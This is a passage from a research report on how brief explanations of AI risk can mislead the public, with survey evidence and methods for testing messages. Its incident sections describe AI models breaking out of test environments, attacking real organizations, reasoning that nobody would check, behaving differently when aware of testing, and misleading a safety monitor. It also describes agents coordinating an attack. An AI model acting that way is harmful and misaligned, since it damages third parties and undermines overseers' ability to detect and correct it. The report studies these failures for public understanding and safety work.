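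The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. But people rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. A newspaper with one front page or a regulator with a fixed budget can give more to one risk only by giving less to others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the findings don't show whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation.

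According to one form of the distraction argument, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which distract from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the investment then made people worry about extinction. A survey experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because the question concerns what companies and governments do.

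### Messages that move people

Campaigners want to know what to say to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly want to mobilize the public in favor of regulation.

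The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

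Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test can't show this because it ranked messages against each other, and something has to come last even if people find every message compelling. The study had no control group that read no messages, and participants weren't given the chance to sign a real petition after reading one. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single one about an AI therapist who made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The researchers suggest that existential risk ranked low because people avoid thinking about death and find an AI takeover too abstract, but they acknowledge that they didn't test these explanations.

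Texts about catastrophe changed people's opinions in the experiments by Hou and by Hoes and Gilardi, and a talk at Harvard seems to have done the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if it is developed unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent over the evening. People who knew least about the subject changed their answers most. However, the study had no comparison group, and people who go to a talk on AI risk are not very typical of the public.

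### Persuasion and understanding

Moving people toward a conclusion can conflict with giving them a correct mental model, one that lets them predict what would happen in cases the message doesn't mention. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such stories may make people overestimate how common these deaths are. The stories could also lead people to take one kind of harm as typical of AI risk in general, as with the vivid examples discussed earlier.

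The paper offers a reasonable defense, which is the hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which would also reduce larger risks. But the paper acknowledges that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. Age limits would seem sensible to a voter who thinks AI is dangerous because children talk to it. A campaign could therefore win that voter's support but leave them satisfied with a rule that does nothing about the larger risks.

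A higher estimate of the risk, like the Harvard audience's, doesn't show that people have a better idea of how the harm would happen. A text that leaves attitudes unchanged may still have given people a poor mental model. Some readers may have become more worried and others less, leaving the average where it was. Readers may also have changed their idea of how AI works without changing their opinion of it. Something like this happened in Chen's second experiment, where the companion video changed what people believed about language models but not how often they went along with Theta. And when two texts have the same effect, both may be equally misleading. Hou's main questions can't rule this out because most had no agreed right answer. Her comprehension questions did, but the text contained all the answers. As with the radon brochures, such questions are a poor test of what readers can work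 out for themselves.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

A better way to check people's mental model of a system is to ask them to predict what it will do and compare their predictions with what it does. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) used this method. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine economic decisions, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice a chatbot would make on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

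In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the chatbot chose. People expected the chatbot to share their own preferences, so those who gave more to strangers predicted it would give more too. Regular AI users were no more accurate. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict what other people would choose, they relied on their own preferences about as much as the first group had, but their predictions were considerably more accurate.

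GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may choose more like people do. Even then, people may still make mistakes by projecting their own tastes onto a chatbot, because people with different tastes expect different things from the same chatbot and can't all be right. Nobody had explained anything to the participants, so they already had these misconceptions. An explanation that doesn't say how an AI system's choices differ from a person's probably won't correct them.

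He and colleagues show mathematically that such errors can leave users worse off when an AI system improves. Suppose that your loss from an AI's decision is the square of its distance from what you would want, and that you think this distance is half what it really is. You could instead make a default choice, with an average loss of 1, or look into the matter yourself, which takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. If the AI is off by 2.1, you expect a loss of 1.05² ≈ 1.10 from using it, so you don't. If an improved AI is off by 1.9, you expect a loss of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 and let it decide, but your actual loss is 1.9² = 3.61.

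People make similar mistakes about what AI can do. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated how well AI systems would perform compared with themselves. Even after seeing evidence to the contrary, they also expected a system that was good at one thing to be good at others, which is a safer assumption about a colleague than about a chatbot.

However, people can predict some complicated systems very well. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying how it worked. Participants guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did well when the algorithm followed a single idea that they already knew and applied it as they would have. When any of these conditions failed,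 they did little better than chance, even if the algorithm only counted words. A language model that sorts posts by whether they are about politics is very complex inside, but most people could guess what it will do.

Popowski and colleagues therefore argue that a mental model can be useful without describing how a system works inside. This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain AI briefly, but the participants were predicting the ordinary behavior of a system they had just watched. An explanation of AI risk has to prepare people for failures they haven't seen, in which the system may no longer fit the familiar idea that made it predictable.

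Lessons about AI have rarely been tested this way. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who played the part of a language model in training rated their own knowledge of AI higher than 133 people in a comparison group (55.2 against 51.4). But people often overrate their own understanding, as the research on zippers and can openers found. Trust in AI fell in both groups, so the drop can't be attributed to the role-play. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) measured behavior instead. Two days after a short workshop, students were better at managing their use of a chatbot in a science task, including noticing when a prompt left out necessary information. The students came from one school, which had assigned them by class schedule rather than at random, and the researchers didn't test whether the skill carried over to new tasks.

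None of these experiments asked people which safeguard would prevent a particular harm. Hou's questions came closest, asking how far testing can prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. People who read the warnings became less confident in testing, and one of the articles they read described experiments that had revealed dangerous behavior. Some may have realized that tests can miss things, while others may have decided that testing is pointless. Either conclusion would have lowered the score.

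## Which short explanations of AI risk are likely to mislead

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a one-sentence explanation of AI risk leads people to choose the wrong safeguard. But a writer can compare the explanation with how AI systems fail and work out where it would mislead readers. This became easier in 2026, when AI systems broke into real organizations' computers during several tests and their developers published long accounts of what happened.

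### One set of incidents, three explanations

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. The model typically has to break into a made-up organization's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In four cases, the instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. The models got into real organizations' systems. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products, because the company wanted to measure what they could do on their own.

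Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the cases and called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the setup around the model. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now blamed the models for "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for "recklessness", or trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, worked together or hidden what they did.

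Someone who had to explain the incidents in one sentence could write any of these:

1. Claude broke out of its test to attack real companies.
2. A setup mistake connected the test to the internet, and Claude attacked real companies because its instructions said they were fake.
3. A setup mistake connected the test to the internet, and Claude kept pursuing its task despite signs that the companies were real.

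Press reports came close to all three. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the models had reached the internet "to hack third-party organizations", which suggests malice, although the reporter may only have meant that the hacking happened after the models got online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incident to the setup: "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) mentioned both the misconfiguration and the flawed reasoning.

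Readers of the first sentence would expect the next incident to involve a model that wants to hurt people and would carry on even if it learned that its victims were real. Anthropic tested something close to this by replaying parts of the worst incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original method, though in 22 percent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

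The second sentence suggests that the problem will end once engineers set up the tests correctly, and that a model will stop if it sees evidence that its target is real. In other replays, the researchers gave Mythos 5 strong hints that the target was real instead of saying so plainly. The hints raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went outside the test about 45 percent of the time with or without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that is also hard to explain as a setup mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose for a test, and the model still took unauthorized actions.

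Readers of the third sentence would expect trouble wherever a model has a task it can't finish by permitted means, even if the task has nothing to do with hacking. That prediction was the most accurate. In simulated software and data engineering jobs, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59 percent of runs. The model had also been able to recognize the signs of real systems that it disregarded during the incident. When the researchers showed separate copies of it the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's actions came with written reasoning in which it clearly stated that the systems were real.

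Even the third sentence fits some of the models better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An unreleased research model stopped on its own once it worked out that its target was real, although replays suggest this was partly luck. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, and when it published its findings, it had only just arranged for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

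### Explanations that make AI sound like ordinary software

People often say that a chatbot *only predicts the next word*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) similarly describes a chatbot's output as "what the model predicts to be the most likely combination of words". This explanation usefully corrects the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers, which up to 45 percent of Americans may hold. Language models do produce text piece by piece, by calculating which pieces are likely to come next.

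The word "only" is misleading, and the judges' guidance doesn't use it. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, so it no longer just imitates documents. Other software can also run the model's text as commands, which lets the model delete files or send messages. The Claude models in the incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours without anyone directing them. A reader who thinks a chatbot can do no worse than write something false may see no harm in giving an AI assistant full access to an email account.

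The campaigner Noah Wilson, who has tried to persuade friends and relatives that AI is dangerous, reports that many of them reasoned this way, replying that it is just a machine without desires and so has no reason to act unpredictably. But Wilson didn't record where they got this idea. The best experimental evidence comes from the videos described in the previous section. In the first experiment of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, people who had watched the video about how language models produce text felt more positive about them (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70) than people who had watched nothing. A writer who wants people to be careful might not expect an explanation of how the models work to reassure them, although feeling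 more positive or confident isn't an error.

The claim that AI *does exactly what it is told* can alarm or reassure people. Wilson uses it as a warning. In one text that Wilson tested on readers, AI systems take goals literally, like the genie in the lamp, and an AI trained not to lose at Tetris pauses the game forever. Anthropic used a similar idea in July to play down the incidents, writing that the models "did what their evaluation asked".

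The Tetris example is real, and developers still have trouble with systems that satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its point. But current models also break instructions they have plainly understood. Anthropic used software to search Mythos 5's training records for cases in which the model recognized a rule and then argued its way around it. In 42 percent of the cases found, the model reasoned that nobody would check, compared with only 13 percent in which it looked for a loophole that kept to the letter of the rule.

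Someone who thinks AI is merely literal-minded will conclude that better instructions are the solution. Better instructions do help. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of cases, but if it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. A company that relied on a carefully written policy instead of restricting what its AI could reach would be making a mistake.

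*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains a hint of this reasoning. It describes an experiment in which 500 Americans read about using chatbots for health advice. After seeing examples of bad answers, one participant said a chatbot's wrong assumption was the user's fault for "not telling the AI ahead of time". That was reasonable for that example but would be a poor general rule, and nothing in the experiment had taught that rule.

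The explanation that *someone programmed it to do that* is also likely to mislead, because nobody writes most of a model's behavior. People build AI systems and are responsible for them, but developers reward results and then find out what the model has learned. Anthropic searched its training for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't find a single one. The idea is still common. In the Searchlight survey, a third of Americans thought that programmers had written down rules for how AI systems write, and one of Wilson's texts says that humans "assign goals and constraints to AI systems".

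It did find a human decision that had probably made things worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on exercises that included impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward was to give up. The company chose the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Nobody programmed the model to be reckless, but the company's choice of version probably made it more so.

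A reader who imagines a programmer behind the attack might conclude that the company wanted it, which makes the company look more sinister than it was. Another might think that an engineer can find and delete the faulty line, and so believe a promise to fix the problem by next week. Either reader might overlook the decisions a regulator should ask about, such as which version to release and why.

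### Explanations that make AI sound like an enemy

Many warnings suggest that AI will want power or turn against us. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote the letter in *AI going rogue?*, a critical review of research on extinction risk from AI.

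Such warnings have a serious argument behind them. Having more money and computing power, and not being switched off, would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so a capable system might seek these things whatever its goal was. Wilson's text explains this carefully, using the example of a future AI that is designing a power plant and tries to prevent people from turning it off, "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal". The short version leaves out the assigned goal, so it describes a machine that wants power for itself.

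The short version may lead readers to think an AI system is safe as long as it shows no ambition or hostility. But the Claude models did their damage while trying to solve the exercises they had been given. In a larger incident, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to find out how a test scored them, even though coordination on that scale sounds like a conspiracy.

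Anyone who monitored AI systems by looking for bad intentions would miss cases like these. Anthropic has an AI monitor that reads records of its models' actions and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

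A future system may still seek power, and a writer who left that argument out would omit what many researchers consider the greatest danger. No one knows whether readers actually conclude that a system without hostility is safe. Wilson showed one of four short texts to each of 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, and 79 percent said the text had made them more concerned, but Wilson asked only about concern and support for regulation. There is some evidence of the opposite mistake, since novices in a study by Rapp and colleagues thought that a chatbot had produced nonsense of its own accord.

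People usually first compare AI with *nuclear weapons* to convey how seriously to take the risk. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, urged world leaders to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Wilson would like people to take AI safety as seriously as nuclear nonproliferation. Neither says that AI causes harm the way a bomb does, but a reader with no other idea of how AI causes harm may assume that it does.

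This reader would be right about some things. The worst outcomes could cross borders, and no country can prevent them alone. Training the largest models takes scarce, expensive chips, much as making a bomb takes scarce uranium or plutonium, so controlling the chip supply might help. But a warhead normally does nothing until somebody decides to use it, while the Claude models caused harm during a safety test even though nobody intended it. A warhead is also only a weapon, while a single AI model may write code, translate letters and plan attacks.

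Governments that thought of AI as being like nuclear weapons might guard against foreign enemies and pay too little attention to accidents in domestic laboratories. A hospital that thought the same way might refuse a harmless scheduling tool as too dangerous. These are guesses based on how people reason from other comparisons, such as the one between electricity and water.

The last of these warnings is that *the danger begins when AI becomes superintelligent*, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything. Writers more often imply this than say it. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found that many link the loss of human control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. One paper divides the future into the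 periods before and after AI becomes conscious.

More capable AI systems deserve more worry because they could do more damage, and people might be unable to correct a system that could outwit them. But the Claude models got into real computer systems with basic, well-known techniques that many human hackers could have used. More advanced models also aren't always more reckless. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33 percent.

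People waiting for AI to cross a threshold may see no need for rules about monitoring or reporting incidents until it does. Nobody has tested this with AI, but a House committee believed that many people similarly misread the first radon guide, taking any level in its lowest range to be safe.

Bareis and colleagues argue that speculation about future catastrophe distracts regulators from harms AI is already causing, and they want more attention to how companies and governments use AI today. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that headlines about catastrophe don't distract ordinary readers in this way, though regulators may be different. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before any of these incidents, so their review shows a lot about how academics imagined AI going out of control but is a poor guide to what has happened since.

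### What a safety test can show

Unlike the other explanations, *it passed its safety tests* is meant to reassure. There is some basis for this, because tests do find faults. In earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, Anthropic had described milder forms of the behavior behind the incidents. In a simulated business, for example, a model called Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, which it had previously called unethical. Yet Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning that Mythos 5 could behave as badly as it did. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and that the model couldn't solve by permitted means.

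Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tries 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If customers give the model a million tasks, it will do serious harm in about 100 of them.

Models can also notice that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might behave worse because nobody gets hurt in a simulation. When Mythos 5.1 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation, they did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake. Asking a model directly may not help much. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that its answer would be private, it admitted in 27 percent of cases that it might be doing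 real harm, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

Experts can disagree about whether a good test result is reassuring. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

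Outside reviews also vary in how much evidence they draw on. For its March review, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also for METR, call their later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on one internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the later review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reader who hears only that independent experts have checked a model can't tell which kind of review it had.

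People who hear that a system passed its tests may stop checking its work, or let it act without supervision in situations that nobody tested. This prediction has better evidence than any of the others. Zhou and colleagues summarize two experiments from 2026. In one, Christina Pfeuffer found that labels describing AI products as trustworthy made people trust them more and intend to use them. In the other, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that a certificate raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it and made them less vigilant. The effects depended on how much people knew about AI and on how the system then performed.

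Other studies found no such effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels did not affect trust, although security seals on shopping sites had increased it. Perhaps people respond to a label only if they know what it means. The men in India made a related mistake when they assumed that a vaccine still being tested must already work.

### The seven explanations compared

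The table lists the main error each explanation invites. "Observed" means researchers or writers have seen people make that error or a similar one, not that the explanation caused it.

| Explanation | Likely wrong conclusion | Decision it could damage | Effect on the risk people see | Evidence that readers make the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It only predicts the next word | It can write false things but can't do anything | How much access to give an AI assistant | Too low | Observed in conversations; cause unknown |
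| It does exactly what it is told | Careful instructions are enough | Whether to restrict what a system can reach | Too low | Observed in one reader; cause unknown |
| It will want power or turn against us | A system that shows no hostility is safe | What to monitor and when to release a model | Too high for hostility, too low for recklessness | Only predicted |
| Someone programmed it to do that | Its makers wanted the harm, or can delete the faulty line | Whom to hold responsible and which repairs to accept | Either | Only predicted, though belief in written rules is common |
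| It is like nuclear weapons | Harm requires an enemy, and every use is grave | Which laboratories to supervise and which uses to allow | Too high for ordinary uses, too low for accidents | Inferred from comparisons used to teach electricity |
| The danger begins when it becomes superintelligent | Nothing needs to be done yet | When to require monitoring | Too low | Inferred from radon |
| It passed its safety tests | It is safe in any situation | How closely to supervise it | Too low | Observed in an experiment on certificates; other studies found no effect |

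Most of these explanations come from the kinds of simplification described earlier, such as a borrowed category or a goal attributed to a process. But readers also make mistakes that no list of simplifications would predict. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, one participant read an example about privacy and concluded that an AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records". Another noticed that a chatbot had mentioned a user's age and decided it was secretly collecting data. Zhou and colleagues chose the examples to make the risks more concrete, but these two participants saw risks that weren't there.

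### When a crude explanation is good enough

A defender of short explanations could reply that most people will never have to explain why an AI system failed. They only have to take the right precaution, and a crude idea may be enough for that, which is close to what fuzzy-trace theory would predict. More accurate warnings can also achieve less than their writers hope. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels disclosing the flattery or its effects slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

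"It only predicts the next word" suits the decision that the judges' guidance is about, because it gives a judge who remembers it a reason to check every case a chatbot cites, without having to know about rewards or commands. But it isn't clear that people act on it. In the second video experiment, the explanation of how language models work made people somewhat more suspicious of answers that contradicted themselves, but an invented court case can be consistent. People who got the explanation went along with consistent answers 87 percent of the time, about as often as everyone else, even though half of those answers were wrong.

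Zhou and colleagues also found little benefit from explaining the mechanism. Some participants read cards about the risks of chatbots, and others also read cards about the causes of those risks, such as chatbots generating text by probability. The risk cards lowered trust. Adding the causes had no clear further effect on trust (p = 0.071) and didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said how. One participant doubted the explanation because chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes".

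The same judge might one day have to decide whether an AI assistant may send emails or change court records without anyone's approval. The next-word explanation would then be worse than no explanation, because it suggests that nothing could go wrong.

The explanation "It will want power or turn against us" is more useful than its critics might expect, because people who believed it would want to cut a dangerous model off from the internet during tests, limit what it could reach and keep a way to shut it down. Anthropic thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. So these people would have asked for the right precaution even if they were wrong about the cause, and their reasoning would have been better than that of someone who trusted the model to stay inside the exercise.

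The explanation that AI will turn against its users fails when people have to decide how to train the next model. Mythos 5 went wrong by refusing to give up on a task, yet by this explanation the safest model would seem to be one that never gives up on what its users ask. Anthropic is now adding more exercises that reward a model for stopping when it can't finish a task by permitted means, and a person who fears only disloyalty could easily mistake that for making the model worse.

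## How to test an explanation before wide use

Experts can find false statements in a draft explanation of a hazard, but they have a poor record of predicting how the public will react to a text.

### Why expert judgment is not enough

In 1988, three leading specialists in risk communication wrote a guide for chemical plant managers, commissioned by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. They reviewed research on explaining an unfamiliar risk by comparing it with a familiar one, and sorted such comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. They also wrote 14 sample statements about a plant that handles ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups of people to judge the statements. The groups' judgments did not correlate with the specialists' predictions.

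In the original study, participants had to imagine that the plant's manager was a friend about to speak to a community group. Critics suggested the predictions might be more accurate in a less friendly setting. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, repeated the study with more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a version with a local plant, an angry town and a manager nobody knew. The predictions failed in both versions. People's rankings also differed so widely that there may have been no single public preference to predict.

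Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had co-written the guide, replied to the original study in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They concluded that communicators should test their messages, but cautioned that Roth and colleagues had used only one scenario and one set of statements. They also described their own experiment, in which 117 people acted as jurors in a made-up case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. Everyone was told that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. Of those given only this figure, 54 percent found the company guilty. The share was 30 percent in a second group, who also saw a table listing diet soda and peanut butter as far riskier, with comments from the company's expert witness. It was 52 percent in a third group, who saw the same material plus another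 expert's criticism of the table.

The groups were small, but the table reassured people much less with the criticism than without it, so testing it alone would have overestimated its effect. Critics will respond to explanations of AI risk too, so a writer should also test an explanation alongside the criticism readers are likely to hear.

Professionals don't seem to be good at predicting which political messages persuade people, either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, studied people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations. These professionals tried to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues and did no better than members of the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

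In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Academics and behavioral science professionals were somewhat more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effect. Expert opinion may therefore help a writer choose which drafts to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

None of these studies asked experts to predict what readers would wrongly infer from an explanation. That might be easier, since theories like Chi's give reasons to expect particular errors. But some errors are hard to foresee, like the ones that came from comparing the atmosphere to a balloon.

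### Choosing the questions

A tester should first list the decisions the text is meant to inform. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, note that a text is easier to write and understand if it is about a specific behavior. A manager deciding what an AI assistant may do at work needs different information from a voter deciding whether to support mandatory safety tests, so one text may not serve both.

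For each decision, the tester then lists the wrong conclusions that could lead people to choose badly. Interviews are the best source of these, but nobody seems to have published suitable interviews about losing control of AI. A tester would therefore have to start with predictions, such as those about the seven explanations in the previous section, and add any other wrong conclusions people draw when they read the draft.

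Suppose the draft is this short text for managers:

> Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks. A system that can't finish a task by permitted means may do something harmful to get it done.

The table gives four transfer questions about it, with the correct answers and the answers to expect from people who hold one of four false models described earlier.

| Question | Correct answer | "It only predicts the next word" | "It does exactly what it is told" | "It will turn against us" | "Someone programmed it to do that" |
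|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI assistant that can run commands on a company's computers has never shown any hostility. A manager tells it to finish a job "whatever it takes". Could it delete files that other people need? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2. The manager adds a clear instruction to leave other people's files alone. Should the company still block the assistant's access to them? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
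| 3. The assistant deletes some of the files. Its developer says an engineer has found the faulty line of code and removed it. Is that likely to have fixed the problem? | No | No clear prediction | No | No | Yes |
| 4. Another assistant can only suggest wording for letters, which an employee checks and sends. Should the company stop using it because of what happened to the files? | No | No | No | Yes | No |

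Each false model produces a different pattern of answers, so the writer can tell from the mistakes what readers believe. Readers who expect AI to rebel would answer the second question correctly for the wrong reason, so that question alone would not identify them. The cautious answer is correct for every question except the fourth, so without the fourth, a text that simply frightened people could get a perfect score.

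The tester also needs evidence for the correct answers. For the second question, the evidence comes from Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, in which a reminder to leave other systems alone often failed once the model had taken a few more steps. The answers in the last four columns are only predictions, which a small pilot could check by asking people what they believe about AI and then how they would answer the questions.

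Someone guessing on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance for companies, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, recommends following such questions with an open one. When testing an explanation of AI risk, the tester could ask "Why?" after each answer. Someone who correctly answers that the AI assistant could delete files, but says this is "because it secretly hates its job", has not understood the text.

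### Listening to people read

In Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff call the think-aloud test the simplest way to test a draft. People from the intended audience read it and say whatever comes to mind. They may stumble over a word, look for something that isn't there or object to the tone. Morgan reports that every evaluation the Carnegie Mellon group ran on its own drafts uncovered important problems.

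Testing often reveals problems that experts would not notice. *Reflections on an interdisciplinary collaboration to inform public understanding of climate change* (Bruine de Bruin and Morgan, 2019) describes testing a set of texts about low-carbon ways to generate electricity. Readers wanted to know how long each kind of plant would last, which the engineers hadn't mentioned because they had already allowed for it in the costs. Readers also found the amount of information overwhelming, so the team gave each technology its own sheet and covered the same topics on every sheet.

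The readings also helped settle arguments between the two researchers. Bruine de Bruin, a psychologist, usually wanted simpler wording, while Morgan, an engineer, wanted to keep the technical details. Their colleague Lauren Fleishman Mayer took the drafts to members of the public and reported back. The two researchers also rewrote an official definition of carbon capture, lowering its reading level from almost grade 18, well beyond a college degree, to about grade 4.

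Simplifying a sentence can make it false, so experts have to check every revision. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say this may take several rounds, until readers find the text clear and experts find it accurate. Testing with readers can also show that the intended audience won't recognize themselves in a text. In Britain, for example, some people over 70 objected to being called old and didn't think of themselves as vulnerable, so they might not realize that a heat warning for "vulnerable older adults" is meant for them.

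Ten readers are enough to find the most common problems. If 20 percent of the audience would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of 10 readers will misread it is 89 percent. If 10 percent would misread it, the chance is only 65 percent. Revising the text between small groups makes more sense than showing one version to everybody. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) reports a test in which 40 people, in four rounds of 10, read a summary of why regulators had approved a medicine.

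These percentages hold only if readers reveal their mistakes, and many won't. Confused readers will usually say so, but those who have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion see no problem to report. A reader of the AI text might say "That's clear" while imagining a programmer who wrote the wrong instructions. The tester should therefore ask the transfer questions at the end of each session, even though 10 people are too few to measure how common an error is.

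### Comparing the draft with other texts

To measure the errors, the tester needs a randomized comparison like the one described at the start, in which one group reads the draft, another reads a rival explanation and a third reads an unrelated text. The third group could instead read nothing, but Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin point out that people who get nothing are more likely to drop out. They suggest using the best available text as the rival, or the most common one if hardly anyone uses the best.

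A new explanation is worth testing against both no explanation and the standard one. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, four messages about COVID-19 each made people more willing to follow public health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One message seemed better than the standard one at first, but did not beat it in a second test about two weeks later. The first result may have been luck, or people's views of the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime. Anyone who picks the best of many drafts should test it again on new people, because the top result is usually partly due to luck.

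The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the tester wants to be able to detect. Suppose a proportion p₁ of people who read the unrelated text get a question wrong, and a proportion p₂ of those who read the draft do. The number needed in each group is approximately

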